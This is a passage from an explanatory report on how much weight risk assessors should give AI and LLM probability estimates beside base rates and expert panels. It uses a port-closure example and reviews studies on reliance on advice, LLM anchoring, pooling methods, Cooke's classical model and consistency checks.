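An engineer who moves their estimate halfway towards that of the worst of these advisers ends up less accurate than if they had ignored the advice. But people often give advice too little weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3, although 0.5 would generally be rational for independent advice. An engineer who uses a weight of 0.3 with an adviser twice as accurate as they are misses about half of the possible improvement.

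### Experiments with AI advice

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played the City Manager Game as part of a university course. Over 32 rounds, they forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a municipal grant programme. After each first forecast, they could see advice labelled as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and then they made a final forecast. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand, so the experiment tests how people respond to these labels and numbers, not how good any real AI system is.

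When players saw one adviser, the fitted weight on its advice was 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. The margins of error were too wide to show that players trusted any adviser more than the others. Averaging each player's own weights gives lower figures, between 0.38 and 0.44. The fitted weights are higher because they give more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the player's first forecast, and players apparently moved a larger share of the way towards the advice in those rounds. This is sensible if the gap is large because the first forecast was poor, but it can also be large because the AI's estimate is badly wrong.

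When players saw forecasts from both AI systems, they gave their own forecast a weight of 0.35 and the two systems a combined 0.65. Adding a second system therefore led players to reduce the weight on their own forecast little or not at all, which is about right if the two systems tend to make the same errors.

The average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6 in the first eight rounds. The game had no comparison group without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from players thinking again rather than from the advice.

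*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment with 991 participants that Metaculus cites. In November 2023, participants forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including migrant arrivals in Europe by sea and the rouble's exchange rate. Some could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, while others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The headline result is easy to misread because the control group also had an LLM, an older and weaker one that gave no forecasts. The experiment therefore doesn't compare people who have an LLM with people working alone.

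The good assistant reduced participants' average error by 24% relative to the control group, and the deliberately biased one reduced it by 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. The similar results are surprising because the biased assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When the researchers asked both assistants directly about migrant arrivals, the biased one's answer was 471% too high and the good one's was 20% too high.

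One question, about the computing rate of the Bitcoin network, explains part of the puzzle. The rate is an enormous number, and some participants seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. The biased assistant's users gave much larger answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced the error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. These figures are less reliable than the original ones because the researchers excluded the question only after seeing the results.

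The biased assistant still helped, perhaps because even a poor estimate prevented some wild guesses, or because the conversation made people think harder. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

### Experts are influenced too

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with predictions from an image-analysis system (not an LLM). The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

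The experts became more accurate overall, and the system's prediction influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. But in about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more experience relied on the system less.

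Some of the 7% may have had nothing to do with the AI system, because people who judge the same image twice often give different answers, and no group repeated the task without AI. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier study that is closer to risk assessment, in which general practitioners estimating patients' cancer risk gave an AI system's advice an average weight of about 0.54.

AI advice can also change what experts tell a decision-maker. Suppose an engineer believes the closure risk is 7% and expects the port authority to average the engineer's estimate with the AI's 12%. The engineer can bring the average back to 7% by reporting 2%. But if the authority never looks at the AI estimate, it will use the 2%. In Liu and Sinchaisri's mathematical model, an adviser can correct perfectly for the AI only if it is certain whether the decision-maker will consult it. The authority can remove the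 temptation to misreport by telling its experts how it will combine the estimates and asking for their honest figures.

### When a whole group has the same adviser

A shared assistant can help individuals while making the group less accurate. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, excluding the Bitcoin question, users of the biased assistant had an average standardised error of 0.47, better than the control group's 0.67. But on the researchers' measure of error for the group median, they scored 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the control group and 0.11 for users of the good assistant. This is probably because a few wild guesses hardly affect a median, but it moves when many people take the same bias from one assistant. Including the Bitcoin question reverses the ranking and makes the biased group's median the most accurate, so Schoenegger and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about groups.

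In his second study, Spiro looked for LLM influence in a real forecasting community, using 179 Metaculus questions that were already open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023 to check whether the crowd had moved towards the forecasts LLMs gave on the same questions.

The crowd's forecasts had moved slightly towards the LLMs' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But forecasts tend to move towards the eventual outcome as news arrives, and the LLMs' answers also tended to lie in that direction. After Spiro allowed for this, the remaining effect was 0.023, which was not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36). An effect of that size would move a crowd 10 percentage points below the LLMs up by about 0.23 points. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting it, and Spiro estimates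 that a proper test would need about 500 questions.

The 95% interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the crowd probably moved less than a tenth of the way towards the LLMs. This is weak evidence that LLMs don't sway the people who use them today. ChatGPT had been public for only about two months by February 2023, and Spiro used later models, including GPT-4o, to measure its supposed influence. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and a few people copying an LLM would hardly change the crowd's median.

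In his third study, Spiro compared the subjects on which people and LLMs tended to give probabilities that were too high or too low. Across five subjects, the two patterns correlated at 0.87 before ChatGPT's launch and −0.28 afterwards. If forecasters had been absorbing the LLMs' biases, the correlation should have risen. But each correlation uses only five averages, one of the post-launch averages covers just six questions, and the change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92).

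Spiro suspects that LLMs learned their biases from human writing. If so, an engineer and an LLM could share a bias without either having influenced the other.

### When an assessor's guess comes back

Suppose the engineer asks an LLM, "We put the closure risk at about 10%. Does that sound right?" Without that figure, the model would have estimated 4%. If it puts a weight of 0.8 on the engineer's figure, it will answer 8.8%. The engineer then averages 10% and 8.8% to get 9.4% and believes that two sources agree, but 90% of the weight in that average is on the engineer's own guess. Averaging the 10% with the 4% would have given 7%.

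Researchers test LLMs for anchoring much as psychologists test people. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a common test in which the model first compares a quantity with a given number and then estimates the quantity. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) cites earlier studies that found anchoring in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and found that prompts meant to prevent it had only limited benefits. The results can depend on the set-up, a problem that *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) illustrates with 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices.

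Some current models are little affected by numbers they are told are random. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models factual questions along with numbers that were 1.5 times too high or too low. When the prompt attributed the numbers to a random generator, they had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the estimates of a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, moved about 95% as far as the numbers did. The questions had known answers, however, and a screening test suggested that GPT-6.1 Sol had already learned many of them. Random numbers may affect it more when nobody knows the answer, as with a port's closure rate.

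An adviser's opinion had more influence in a separate test about everyday decisions. Jhang told the models that an independent adviser had reviewed a person's circumstances and favoured one of two options. Switching the adviser's choice changed every model's probability by more than 5 percentage points on average. An informed adviser's opinion is evidence for a model as much as for a person, so this isn't necessarily a flaw, but it is a mistake to treat the model's reply as a second, independent opinion.

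Including a good estimate in the prompt can even improve an LLM's forecast. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17–28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. An assessor should therefore ask for the model's estimate in a new conversation, without mentioning a figure or a preferred answer, and combine the estimates afterwards. The model can then review the engineer's reasoning, but any revised estimate should not count as independent, because the model may simply give in, as one persona did on the ransom question.

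### Ignoring good advice

Using AI advice too little can do as much harm as relying on it too much, and it is harder to notice because unused advice leaves no trace in the final estimate. In the City Manager Game, players sometimes had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice. Even when the code had only four characters, they made no attempt in 46% of rounds. Across ten rounds with codes of various lengths, 20 of the 69 players never obtained the advice. Some may reasonably have decided that the city's AI, whose advice they could already see, was enough. Still, a small inconvenience seems to have put many off, and a risk assessor faces a bigger one when an AI system requires a separate login or a formal request.

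People may also stop using a system after seeing it make a mistake. Liu and Sinchaisri cite research by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues on this reaction, known as algorithm aversion. It is a particular problem with rare events, because a good forecast can look like a mistake. If a system gives a 2% chance of a closure and the port closes, the engineer may stop trusting the system, even though events given a 2% chance should happen about one time in fifty.

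If a question will be resolved in a few months, an engineer with no forecasting record who moves their estimate only 30% of the way towards the forecast of one of the best specialised systems is probably moving too little. The same caution is easier to defend for a latent quantity, which can't be observed directly, because the system has no comparable record on such estimates. Experience can also justify caution, but only if it has made the expert more accurate, so the experienced pathologists' lower reliance on AI doesn't by itself show better judgement.

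### Which remedies have researchers tested?

People who make their own estimate before seeing the AI's can still be influenced by it. The City Manager players and the pathologists all recorded their estimates first, and many still changed them a lot after seeing the AI's. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's figure first, so the results don't show whether estimating first reduced its influence.

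Indirect evidence suggests that people might be less influenced by an AI estimate if they make their own first. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people anchored more strongly on a number they saw before the background information than on one they saw afterwards. The average distance between their estimate and the number was 51% of the distance between the number and the true value when the number came first, and 68% when it came second. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the numbers weren't AI advice and the paper's reported effect size (0.52) is smaller than its own averages imply (about 0.8). Estimating first is still worthwhile because it provides an unaided human estimate to compare with the AI's.

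Showing the AI's evidence but withholding its number is a plausible compromise, but these experiments didn't test it properly. Schoenegger and colleagues' control group received no forecasts, but it also used a much weaker model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of withholding forecasts from the effect of the weaker model. A skewed selection of evidence could also raise the engineer's estimate even if the engineer never saw the AI's 12%.

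Asking people to consider the opposite case has reduced the influence of ordinary anchors. In a study published in 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer found that a suggested price influenced car experts less if they first considered reasons it might be wrong. The engineer could do the same with the 12%, but should look for reasons it might be too low as well as too high. Looking only for objections would encourage the engineer to give the estimate too little weight.

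This remedy is less dependable for LLMs. Jhang cites work by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored to a number in the prompt even when told to reason step by step or ignore the number. In Jhang's own tests, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the anchoring measure from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. Leaving the number out of the prompt avoids this anchoring.

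Explanations can make advice more persuasive without helping people judge it. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions, so the result may not carry over to forecasts. An explanation is still useful if it contains claims the engineer can check, such as the number of closures in a particular set of ports.

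Letting people adjust the advice may reduce under-use. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. The authority could let engineers adjust an AI estimate as long as they record their first estimate, the AI's figure, their final estimate and the reason for any change. Once outcomes are known, it could compare each engineer's weight on advice in cases where the AI's figure was closer to the truth and cases where the engineer's first estimate was closer. An engineer whose weight is 0.5 in both cases follows good and bad advice equally.

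## How much weight should an AI estimate get beside base rates, past cases and expert studies?

An AI estimate that nobody can score, such as the port's annual closure rate, should usually get a small weight, though no formula gives the exact amount. A forecast of an event that will soon resolve can deserve much more weight. For the port, one reasonable set of weights combines the 2% base rate, the expert panel's 5% and the AI systems' 12% into an estimate of roughly 4%.

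### Starting from the base rate

The base rate comes first because it counts actual closures, six in 300 port-years. Its 95% interval is about 0.7% to 4.3%. The panel's 5% is slightly above that range, and the AI systems' 12% is far above it. Either estimate could still be right, because this port may differ from the comparable ones, but then somebody should be able to say how.

A narrower reference class might fit the port better. Suppose it lies on an exposed coast, and exposed ports account for 50 of the 300 port-years and three of the six closures. Their closure rate is 6% a year, compared with 1.2% for the sheltered ports, which had the other three closures in 250 port-years. But with so few closures, the true rate for exposed ports could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

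The analyst can use both groups and let the sheltered ports count for less. If their 250 port-years are worth about 100 from exposed ports, they contribute 1.2 closures in 100 port-years. Adding the exposed ports' record gives 4.2 closures in 150 port-years, or 2.8%. The figure of 100 is a guess, but anyone can see it and change it. Starting from all 300 port-years and then adding the exposed ports would count the exposed ports' closures twice.

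An analyst can adjust for known changes more easily after reading the past cases and sorting them by cause. Suppose storms caused three of the six closures, strikes caused two, and a grounded ship caused one. If severe storms are now 50% more frequent and a new labour contract halves the risk of strikes, the expected count becomes 4.5 + 1 + 1 = 6.5, and the rate rises only from 2% to 2.2%.

The same breakdown is a good test of the 12%. Storms account for one percentage point of the 2% base rate, so if nothing else had changed, they would have to close the port 11 times as often as before to bring the total to 12%.

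### Asking an LLM to use base rates

Telling an LLM to start from the base rate seems to help only slightly. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 variations on a plain forecasting prompt, using four models and 100 ForecastBench questions. Asking first for the historical frequency of similar events improved the average Brier score by 0.011, and asking in how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen improved it by 0.014.

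Neither gain was statistically significant in the main analysis. Both were significant in a simpler test, but that test did not account for repeated use of the same questions and models, so it made the evidence look stronger than it was. In a second experiment, which added OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, prompts that combined the base-rate instructions with other promising ones gave no reliable improvement.

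A prompt that told the models to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.030, a significant difference. Forecasts made with this prompt were on average 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain prompt, so it apparently made the forecasts more extreme without making them better informed.

These models are old and had no search tool, and their Brier scores of about 0.21 were not much better than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always answering 50%. Without search, any frequency a model uses either comes from its training data or is made up. The experiment didn't test models given a real record by the analyst, such as 6 closures in 300 port-years. Supplying a record seems better anyway, since the analyst can calculate the rate in a minute and then knows which ports it covers.

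### Two ways to average

The simplest way to pool several probabilities is the linear average. Each probability p gets a weight w, and the weights add up to one:

pooled p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

The main alternative averages the log odds, which are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then converts the result back into a probability:

L = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) + w₃ ln(p₃/(1 − p₃))

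pooled p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ)

For small probabilities, the log-odds average is lower than the linear one unless all the estimates are the same. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which one expert puts a probability at 1% and another puts it at 10%. The linear average is 5.5% and the log-odds average is 3.2%.

The post argues for 5.5%. That is clearly correct if one expert is right and you have no idea which, because equal chances of 1% and 10% average to 5.5%. The log-odds average makes more sense if each expert has seen only part of the evidence. It also ensures that a discovery that doubles every expert's odds doubles the pooled odds, which isn't generally true of the linear average.

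Both methods can go badly wrong when estimates are far apart. Suppose one inspector thinks a quay wall has a 50% chance of collapsing this year, and another thinks the chance is one in a million. The log-odds average is 0.1%, but few people would keep unloading ships there after hearing the first estimate. The linear average of 25% is much safer. But an equally weighted linear average of two estimates is always at least half the higher one, so a single careless estimate of 10% would keep the result at 5% or more, however good the evidence for 0.1%.

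### Pooling the port's three numbers

The table shows the port's estimates pooled both ways. In the second row, each of the three AI systems counts as a separate source. The last row leaves out the AI systems but keeps the other two weights in the same proportion as in the row above.

| Weights (base rate, experts, AI) | Log-odds average | Linear average |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5.0% | 6.3% |
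| One vote per AI system: 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Judged: 0.5, 0.35, 0.15 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| No AI: 0.59, 0.41, 0 | 2.9% | 3.2% |

The second access channel pays for itself if the annual probability of a long closure is above 6%. Counting three similar AI systems as three separate sources would raise the combined estimate above that threshold. Together they are worth little more than one independent source, so they should share the weight of one. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest doing much the same with epidemic models, by grouping similar ones, combining each group, and then combining the groups. With equal weights, the choice of average also determines whether the channel is worth building, because one method gives 5.0% and another gives 6.3%.

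The weights of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones. The base rate gets the most weight because it is the only one of the three based on a count of closures of the right length. The panel comes next because its members can consider facts about this port, and the AI systems come last because nobody has scored them on closure rates.

An analyst can check the weights by working out how accurate each one implies its source is. If the three sources have independent errors and no consistent bias, each source's weight should be proportional to 1 divided by the square of its typical error on the log-odds scale. A count of six has a typical error of about 1/√6 = 0.41, or a factor of about 1.5 in the odds. A weight of 0.15 for the AI estimate then implies that it is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.1. An analyst who thinks a factor of four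 is more realistic should cut the weight to about 0.05. Two LLM panels differed so much on the number of cybercriminals that a factor of four doesn't seem too pessimistic.

Where outcomes are known, assessors can estimate the AI's weight from data. The best weight depends on how good the alternative is. When *AIA Forecaster*'s forecasts were mixed with prices from heavily traded markets, the best weight for the AI was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. On ForecastBench's market questions, where the prices were less accurate than the system, it was 0.87, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.00.

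### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by testing them. Before the real questions, the experts answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say these should come from the experts' own field. For each question, an expert usually gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an engineer's percentiles for the hours a channel was closed last winter are 10, 40 and 120, the engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that it was closed for less than 10 hours and a 5% chance that it was closed for more than 120.

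Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation:

1. **Sort the true answers.** Count how many fall below the expert's 5th percentile, between the 5th and 50th, between the 50th and 95th, and above the 95th. For a well-calibrated expert, the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
2. **Measure the mismatch.** With N seed questions, observed shares s and expected shares p, calculate T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), adding up over the four groups.
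3. **Turn it into a calibration score.** The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. It comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.
4. **Score the information.** An expert with narrow ranges gets a higher information score than one with very wide ranges.
5. **Set the weights.** Multiply the two scores, give zero to anyone with a calibration score below a cut-off, and rescale the rest to add up to one. Then take the linear average of the experts' distributions.

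Suppose two port engineers each answer 20 seed questions. For the first engineer, the true answers fall into the four groups 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, so T is 0 and the calibration score is 1. For the second, the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, which means eight true answers fell outside the engineer's ranges when only two should have. T is about 12.4 and the calibration score is 0.006. Even if the second engineer's information score is twice as high because of narrower ranges, that engineer gets only about 1% of the weight.

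Such a severe penalty matters because poor calibration is common. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications of the method were statistically accurate. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the 33. But that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours the performance weights. Testing on the real questions is rarely possible, because experts were consulted when the answers were unavailable.

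There also have to be enough seed questions, and they have to differ from one another. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a suggestion that the method probably needs more than ten. If all 20 questions were about storm closures in the same year, one unusual hurricane season could make every engineer look badly calibrated. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In Calleo's simulations with related questions, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%.

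### Testing an AI system with seed questions

The authority could give an AI system the same seed questions as its engineers and calculate the system's weight the same way. Lorenz and Fritz used only the pooling step of Cooke's model in their ice-sheet study and gave every persona an equal weight, so their result doesn't show how well LLMs would perform on the seed questions.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* does use seeds, but with a simpler score. It averages the logarithm of the probability each model gave to the right answer, and gives more weight to models with higher averages. With three strong models, the weighted average answered 88.0% of questions correctly on the harder of two exams, against 86.0% for a plain average. With seven models of mixed quality, the figures were 87.8% and 83.8%. The best single model in the mixed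 group scored 88.0%, so the weights mostly kept the weaker models from lowering the group's accuracy.

Both exams are public, and the models may have seen the answers in training. The seed and test questions came from the same exams, so memorization could have helped with both. At the port, it could help only with the seed questions. A model could earn a high weight by recalling 20 published closure figures, but it would have no figure to recall for the port's true closure rate. Such seed questions are worthless because they measure recall, and the authority wants to know how well the system judges something it can't look up.

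Search can also spoil seed questions by revealing their outcomes. When the AIA Forecaster's developers tried OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, it seemed to beat every other model they tested. They called its performance a mirage after finding that about 17% of its news searches had revealed something about the outcome, which affected 57% of the questions. Under Cooke's rules, the model would have received a large weight because of this leaked information.

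Switching search off prevents this, but the test then measures a different system from the one the authority will use. Asking for predictions is safer because the answers don't exist yet, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* calls them preferable for human experts too. The authority could ask for next month's average waiting time for ships, the hours of crane downtime, or the depth that the next channel survey will find. It could also use unpublished figures from its own files. Even so, a good score would be stronger evidence that the system understands port operations than that it can tell a 2% annual risk from a 12% one.

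### Correcting an estimate from past errors

An analyst can also correct the AI's estimate without changing its weight. The AIA Forecaster's developers found that LLMs give estimates too close to 50%, perhaps 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. One correction, a form of Platt scaling, multiplies the log odds by a constant greater than one, which moves forecasts further from 50%.

The correction's constant can be fitted to past questions or fixed in advance. Without a correction, the system's Brier score on one ForecastBench round was 0.1140. Fitting the constant to other questions from the same round improved the score to 0.1071, but fitting it to a different collection of questions improved it only to 0.1104, about half as much. A fixed constant of √3, which two theorists had proposed, gave 0.1076. So a fitted correction works best when the questions it was fitted to closely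 resemble the new one.

Multiplying the log odds of the authority's 12% by √3 may not be justified, even though it would lower the estimate to 3.1%, between the base rate and the expert panel's estimate. The correction comes from yes/no questions about events, and nobody has a set of known closure rates to show that LLMs exaggerate those in the same way. Cassi found that some newer systems don't need the correction at all.

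LLMs can also err in the other direction. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, such as the share of a group with a particular health condition. On percentages from a US health survey, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. The √3 correction would have lowered the 18.0% to about 7%.

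The models' 95% intervals were much worse than their best guesses, containing the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Hobor and colleagues corrected this with conformal prediction, which widens new intervals based on past errors. For each question with a known answer, they divided the error in the model's best guess by the width of its interval. They then chose a number, q, at least as large as about 95% of those ratios, and replaced each new interval with the best guess plus or minus q times the original interval's width.

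Suppose an AI system estimates 12% for the port, with a range of 9% to 15%. If q is 1.5, the corrected range extends 9 points either side of 12% (1.5 times the original 6-point width), from 3% to 21%. That range overlaps with the base rate's, so the two sources no longer contradict each other. The method brought most of the models' ranges close to 95% coverage, but it assumes that the new question resembles the old ones. It also needs at least 19 past questions to produce a 95% range, and with so few, q is the largest ratio among them.

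Web search greatly improves forecasts of events, but it gave mixed results here. In a small preliminary test, it raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. The statistics were calculated from raw data and didn't appear in published sources, so the searches may have found similar figures with different definitions. The same could happen in a search for the closure rate of a particular kind of port.

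### The dispute over extremizing

Researchers also disagree about whether to push a pooled forecast towards 0 or 1, which they call extremizing. Supporters argue that separate pieces of evidence should add up. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a coin has an unknown bias, and every possible chance of heads is equally likely at first. Two experts each see a different flip come up heads and raise their probability of heads on the next flip from 1/2 to 2/3. Any average of the two is 2/3, but someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4, so the average is too close to 1/2.

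If both experts had watched the same flip, 2/3 would be right. The case for extremizing therefore gets weaker as forecasters share more information. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows that with enough overlap, it can be better to make the pooled forecast less extreme. However, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, under its assumptions, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to harm, though improvement is not guaranteed.

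For rare events, the point a forecast is moved away from matters even more than how far it is moved. The usual correction moves forecasts away from 50%, but by the logic of the coin example, they should move away from what everyone believed before seeing any evidence. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a place where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so an extremized forecast should be above 30%, whereas moving it away from 50% would lower it.

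In the port example, multiplying the log odds of the 3.6% pool by √3 gives 0.34%, an absurd result far below all three of the estimates that went into it. Applying the same factor to the pool's distance from the 2% base rate gives 5.6%. That would make sense only if the panel's and the AI systems' estimates were based on separate evidence of extra danger. They are probably based on many of the same documents, so it is better to leave the pool at 3.6%.

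### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI estimate is partly based on the other estimates. The expert study and the closure record may have been in the model's training data or turned up in a search, and the trade press may have repeated both. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes LLM estimates as reflecting the data and refinement that went into training. To avoid this overlap, Lorenz and Fritz looked for expert studies published after their models' training data ended, and found two.

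The danger of double counting is greatest when the estimates agree. Suppose the AI systems had given 5% instead of 12%. With equal weights, the log-odds average of the base rate and the expert panel's estimate is 3.2%, and adding the AI's 5% raises it to 3.7%. If the AI took its 5% from the panel's report, the increase reflects no new information, because the average counts the panel's estimate twice.

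The expert panel has the same problem, since its members probably knew about the 6 closures in 300 port-years. Their estimate of 5% may already be the base rate plus an adjustment for this port. If the report on the panel describes that adjustment, the analyst can assess it directly. Otherwise, the record probably has more influence than its weight of 0.5 suggests.

To find out what the AI adds, the analyst can give it the base rate and ask which evidence moved its answer away from that figure, and by how much. Going from 2% to 12% multiplies the odds by about 6.7. Suppose the system lists four reasons:

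| Reason the AI gives | Multiplies the odds by | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|---|
| An article saying that one port in eight closes each year | 2.2 | Its survey counted closures of a single day |
| The expert panel's estimate of 5% | 1.7 | Already in the pool |
| A survey showing that the channel is silting up faster | 1.5 | New and relevant |
| Worsening relations with the dockworkers | 1.2 | New and relevant |

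Only the last two are both sound and new. Together they multiply the odds by 1.8, which raises the base rate from 2% to about 3.5%. This removes most of the gap between 2% and 12%, and the remaining increase depends on a claim about silt that an engineer can check.

The factors may not explain the estimate, because an LLM can write a tidy list of reasons after the fact. Changing the evidence is a better test. The analyst can turn search off and ask the question in several new conversations, first with only the closure record, then with the silt survey added, then with the expert study instead. If the answer is 12% every time, the documents didn't produce it. If adding the survey moves the answer from 3% to 4%, the survey has roughly the effect the system reported. Each version needs several runs because answers vary by chance.

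An engineer should still decide how much the silt matters. The survey might be new to the AI system but familiar to the expert panel, in which case the 5% already accounts for it.

### The case for a high weight, and for none

The best argument for giving the AI estimate a high weight is that the alternatives are weak. The base rate is drawn from six closures and includes no information specific to this port. An expert study may be years old, and most experts in the classical-model studies were poorly calibrated. A good forecasting system uses this month's news, considers hundreds of sources and can draw on many small clues that no analyst would list separately. The best systems now match excellent human forecasters on short-term questions. An authority with no market price to consult could reasonably give such a system more than half the weight when estimating whether the port will close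 for more than a week before the end of next month.

The best argument for using AI only to find evidence is that its estimate adds nothing once the analyst has that evidence. If the silt survey is real, the analyst can adjust the base rate for it. If the system can't point to anything beyond the record and the expert study, its 12% reflects either double counting or an error and should get zero weight. *AIA Forecaster*, whose developers have reason to promote their system, warns that success on one forecasting task is hard to extrapolate even to tasks that seem related, and that the work doesn't remove the need for human oversight when the stakes are high.

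For an annual closure rate, the second argument is stronger, but following it requires the analyst to judge how much each piece of evidence matters, which people also do badly. A small weight such as 0.15 is a fair compromise when there isn't time to trace the evidence. When there is time, the analyst should adjust the base rate for the evidence that holds up and leave out the AI's number, since including both would count the silt twice.

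At this port, the channel isn't worth its cost whether the AI estimate gets a small weight or none. Averaging on log odds gives a probability of 2.9% without the AI estimate and 3.6% with it weighted at 0.15, both below the 6% that would justify the channel. With the other two weights kept in proportion, the AI estimate would need a weight of about 0.5 on log odds, or 0.32 in a linear average, to reach 6%. An official who wants to build the channel because of the AI estimate would have to defend a weight at least that high.

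## What should be checked before an AI estimate informs a decision?

An assessor should first check that the AI system answered the right question, then test whether its answers are steady and consistent, and finally consider whether the remaining doubt could change the decision. An estimate can pass these checks and still be wrong, because only comparison with real outcomes tests accuracy. For a latent quantity, even that comparison is indirect.

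The table lists the checks in the order they are done. They are in addition to writing down a human estimate first, opening the cited sources, removing evidence to see whether the answer changes, and pooling the result with the base rate.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | An answer about a different event, period or unit | A precise question that doesn't matter to the decision |
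| Repeat it in several wordings and runs | Answers that depend on luck or phrasing | Errors the system makes every time |
| Test logical consistency | Answers that can't all be right | Wrong answers that fit together |
| Run a backtest | A system that does badly even on past events | Good scores that come from knowing the outcome |
| Run a forward test | Poor accuracy on new short-term questions | Errors on rare or distant events |
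| Compare the range with the decision threshold | Doubt that could change the choice | Mistakes in the cost and damage figures |
| Keep a record | Unexplained changes and untraceable numbers | A wrong estimate that someone recorded carefully |

### Restate the question

A usable question specifies an event, a date, a condition and a unit. "How likely is the port to close?" is too vague. A usable version would be "What is the probability, in per cent, that the port will close to all cargo ships for more than seven days in a row, starting between 1 January and 31 December 2027, if it has no second channel?" A question about an annual rate should specify the years the rate covers.

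A mistake about the time period could explain most of the difference between the AI estimates and the port's closure record. If the AI systems took "the chance of a closure" to cover the port's five-year plan, their 12% estimate would be only about 2.5% a year, close to the record's 2% base rate.

The assessor should ask the system to state the event and its starting figure before it gives a probability. On SaferAI's ransom question, this would have revealed the $165,000 starting figure that Claude Opus 4.1 never mentioned in its written reasons. A colleague who hasn't seen the estimate can also read the question and say which closures would count.

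A precise question can still fail to cover the losses that matter to the decision. For example, if shipping companies start to leave after three days, the probability of a closure lasting more than seven days leaves out much of the loss.

### Repeat it in several wordings and runs

The assessor should ask the question about twenty times, for example five times in each of four wordings, and start a new conversation each time. Suppose three wordings give averages of 11%, 12% and 13%, but "In how many of 1,000 port-years would this happen?" gives 5%. This gap shows that the estimate depends on the wording, though not which answer is right. Asking twenty times in the first wording alone would have given steady answers and missed the gap.

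Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer considerably. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested prompts with the same intended meaning on a rating task. Restructuring the clauses moved the ratings by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms made little difference. Forecasts may be less sensitive than ratings, but an assessor can easily check by rewording the question and comparing the estimates.

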